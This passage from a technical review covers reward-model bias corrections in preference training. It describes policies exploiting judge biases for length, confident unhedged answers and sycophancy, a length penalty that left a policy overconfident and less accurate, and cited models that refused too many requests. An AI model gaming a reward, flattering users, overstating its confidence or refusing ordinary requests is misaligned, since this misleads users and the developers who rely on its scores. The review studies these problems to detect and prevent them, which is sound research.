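corrected score = score − (p · w) × (p · h)

This has the same form as the other subtractions, with p · w as the points per unit of length and p · h as the length. But this length is the reward model's internal measure, so developers don't have to guess whether the relationship between word count and points is a straight line or a curve.

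Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to a wrong one of ordinary length. An unbiased model should do this equally often whether the correct solution is concise or wordy. An older model, based on DeBERTa, preferred the correct solution more often when it was wordy, while several newer models preferred it less often when it was wordy. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in both cases without making the models less accurate on concise solutions.

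They used the same method on hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. After the correction, the reward models generally scored the direct version higher on questions they had ranked correctly without hedges, and the hedged version higher on questions they had ranked wrongly. The method also reduced biases related to the order of answers and did not significantly lower accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

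Sycophancy resisted the method, as did a tendency to reward or penalize answers for resembling a particular language model's writing. Fein and colleagues think these biases depend too much on context for a single direction to capture. For instance, agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong.

The method needs access to the judge's internal activity, so a developer who rents a judge from another company can't use it. Fein and colleagues also tested only reward models that output a number. A generative reward model reaches its verdict over many words of reasoning, so correcting only the final hidden state might have little effect.

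### Repairing the policy afterward

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and undo the unwanted style later. Training against the judge made Raj and colleagues' policy better at programming and knowledge questions, but the policy also learned to put short answers in full sentences. On reading tests that expect an exact phrase from a text, this added a median of 9 to 17 tokens and lowered scores by 24 to 38 points.

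To reverse the damage, they used the policy from before this training as a teacher. The newer policy wrote answers, the teacher gave its probabilities for each next token, and further training moved the newer policy toward those probabilities. None of the 29,988 prompts used in this step came from the damaged tasks. The newer policy recovered 81% of what it had lost across six tests. It also kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and about three-quarters of its gains in programming and mathematics.

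Averaging the weights of the two models takes less compute, but it recovered only 41% of the loss on the reading tests, compared with 84% for the teacher. However, the teacher also made the policy more like the earlier model in other ways, and scores on school mathematics in Indian languages fell by 4.8 points. This method also requires an earlier model that already behaves as desired. If the reference policy already opened half of its answers with a compliment, it could not teach the trained policy to stop.

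### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

The GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues shows how a correction can work as intended and still do harm. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against a fitted reward model from the Skywork family, with β = 0.02. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and trained four policies at each setting. They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, asking them to state how likely each answer was to be right, and on another 1,000 from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

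| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

After training with a length penalty of λ = 8, the policies got far more trivia questions wrong but were slightly more confident in their answers, and their confidence was a less reliable guide to which answers were right. They were no more likely than before to abandon a correct answer when the user questioned it. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

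Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They think the penalty led the policies to drop their hedges, leaving the confident answers that reward models tend to favor. Scores on the multiple-choice test held steady, which suggests the policies had not become less capable in general.

A reward model's bias toward confident answers would explain the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points to 43, and 15 of the extra 19 points came from lower accuracy. It is not obvious why learning to hedge less would also make a policy less accurate on trivia questions. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the bias caused the change. They propose checking whether the reward model's scores rise with stated confidence among answers of equal length to the same prompt.

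The length penalty may also have been too large. Without it, training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. At λ = 4, answers were slightly shorter than before training, and the 4-point loss of accuracy was within the margin of error. Accuracy clearly fell only at λ = 8, at least twice the penalty needed to cancel the growth in length. Even there, the four policies varied a lot, and the plausible range for their accuracy was 29% to 52%. The experiment also used only one starting model and one reward model. It is better evidence against a large length penalty than against correcting for length at all.

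Other work suggests that the problem is not unique to this experiment, and that a policy still has many other biases to exploit once length is no longer rewarded. Lamparth and colleagues cite *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), in which three models trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training. Their remaining fault was refusing too many requests, though the paper showed this with examples and did not measure it. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) tested the same Skywork reward model on pairs of answers of equal length. The reward model favored 10 of 17 suspected features that a leading language model judged to be faults, including invented details and triple spaces between words.

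### Relocation with two traits

The arithmetic that makes a small bias grow also shows how a correction can move it. Suppose the judge rewards both length and confidence, and measure each in standard deviations. Let a be the points for one extra standard deviation of length and b the points for one of confidence. Let r be the correlation between the two traits among the reference policy's answers. If both follow bell curves, the best policy under a KL penalty changes by

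change in length = (a + r × b) / β

change in confidence = (b + r × a) / β

The terms with r appear because rewarding one trait also changes the other. Longer answers usually contain more hedges, so r is negative here. The table uses r = −0.5, a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and β = 0.1, and shows what happens as developers correct more strongly for length.

| Correction for length | Points left for length | Change in length | Change in confidence |
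|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Half | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Full | 0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Twice the bias | −0.2 | −2.5 | +2.0 |

Without a correction for length, training doesn't change the policy's confidence, even though the judge rewards confidence. The judge also rewards length, and longer answers contain more hedges, which offset the gain in confidence. Removing the reward for length removes this offset, so confidence rises by one standard deviation, although the judge's preference for it hasn't changed. A developer who examined the uncorrected policy would have had no reason to suspect that preference.

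GRPO can make this worse. If scores differed only because of these two traits, the full correction would cut their standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.10. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the remaining preference for confidence would count about 1.7 times as much.

Relocation depends on the sign of the correlation. Suppose the second trait were opening with a compliment, and longer answers did this more often, so that r was positive. At r = +0.5, with the other numbers unchanged, the full correction for length would reduce both biases, cutting the rise in length from 2.5 standard deviations to 0.5 and the rise in compliments from 2.0 to 1.0.

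Removing the reward for length can also lower quality, whether or not the pressure moves to another trait. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.1 with true quality, while confidence has none. The reward for length was then raising quality slightly by accident, and removing it lowers average quality by 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.2 standard deviations.

### Why a fixed set of answers can't reveal it

Most researchers test a correction on a fixed set of answers. They check that the corrected score no longer rises with length and is still higher for the better answer in most pairs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

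The proof uses a judge that adds one point for each standard deviation of quality, of length and of some other unwanted trait. The correction removes the points for length. The judge, the correction and the test answers then stay the same while the reference policy varies. Four reference policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their answers. With β = 1, training on the corrected score instead of the original one has these effects:

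| Correlation of length with the other trait | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the other trait | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with more of the other trait |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Relocation, with worse answers |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The published proof gives the first correlation the opposite sign in the middle two rows, so the other trait falls instead of rising. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction.)

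The test answers don't come from any of these policies, so every test gives the same result in all four cases. Adding more answers or checking for more biases doesn't help, because the missing information is how the traits correlate in answers from the policy that developers are about to train.

The theorem shows that such tests can mislead, but not how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed test had a correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results. Fixed tests can therefore still help to reject poor corrections with little compute.

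However, if the test answers come from the reference policy and developers know β, they can weight each answer by exp(score/β) to estimate how the trained policy would behave. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another 12 measured the optimized policy and found that it had improved, but didn't report enough about other unwanted traits to rule out that the bias had moved to one of them. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy had improved. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, the trait most likely to change when length is penalized.

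The 12 corrections that improved their policies may have had no side effects, or side effects too small to matter. But their developers didn't check whether the bias had reappeared elsewhere, so they can't claim to have removed it.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing the answers of policies optimized with and without the correction. They advise developers to measure the change in quality and in several other traits, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They prove that these measurements are enough to distinguish the four outcomes. This result is nearly true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by the same two changes. It also assumes that developers can measure quality and have listed every trait that matters. In practice, developers can show only that the bias hasn't moved to any of the traits they measured.

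Sycophancy belongs on the list because it also correlates with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic replies, though it didn't measurably do so in the GRPO experiment.

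### The case for a partial correction

Fein and colleagues argue that a correction can be worth using even if it doesn't eliminate a bias. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this is not a rival group's view. A developer has to choose among imperfect rewards, and leaving a known bias in place also has drawbacks.

The best-of-n tests by Lamparth and colleagues offer some support. Removing the length direction weakened the correlation between length and score within AlpacaEval prompts in all five reward models, including one that had slightly favored shorter answers. After controlling for length, answers chosen by the corrected scores beat those chosen by the original scores slightly more than half the time for four reward models (51.5% to 54.4%), but clearly lost for the fifth (46.2%). Nobody measured the effect on confidence or sycophancy. Still, a developer who ran the same test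 could use the correction only for the reward models it helped.

A correction can also be worth making when it moves some of the bias to another trait. In the two-trait example, correcting for half of the length bias reduces the growth in length from 1.5 standard deviations to 0.5, but confidence rises by 0.5. That could be a good trade for a tool that drafts product descriptions, but in one that answers medical questions, a little padding is probably safer than overconfidence. Developers can't tell from the reward which fault is worse, so they have to decide that before they choose how strongly to correct.

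Trying several correction strengths also helps explain why a correction failed. If a full correction lowers quality but a weaker one raises it, the full correction was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the extra length probably included useful content, such as the steps of an explanation, and developers need a more precise way to target padding.

### A test before use

A correction for length or style should pass a test on the policy it produces:

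1. Train policies with and without the correction from the same starting model, using several random seeds. If this is too expensive, use best-of-n, although it won't reveal habits that the model learns only through training. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from another family.
2. Include at least one correction weaker than the full one.
3. Have the policies answer new prompts, and measure quality with a gold standard that is independent of the reward. Include questions with known answers, since a judge may share the reward's liking for confidence.
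4. Measure length, formatting, stated confidence, sycophancy and refusals in the same answers.
5. Report how widely the scores spread before and after the correction. With a fixed β, a narrower spread weakens training as a whole, which could shorten answers without removing the bias.

The correction passes if the targeted trait becomes less common, quality doesn't fall, and no other unwanted trait grows by more than a limit set in advance. By this standard, the penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens fails. The result for the penalty of 4 points is inconclusive, because four training runs were too few to tell whether the 4-point drop in trivia accuracy was real. A developer who wanted to use it would have to train more policies first.
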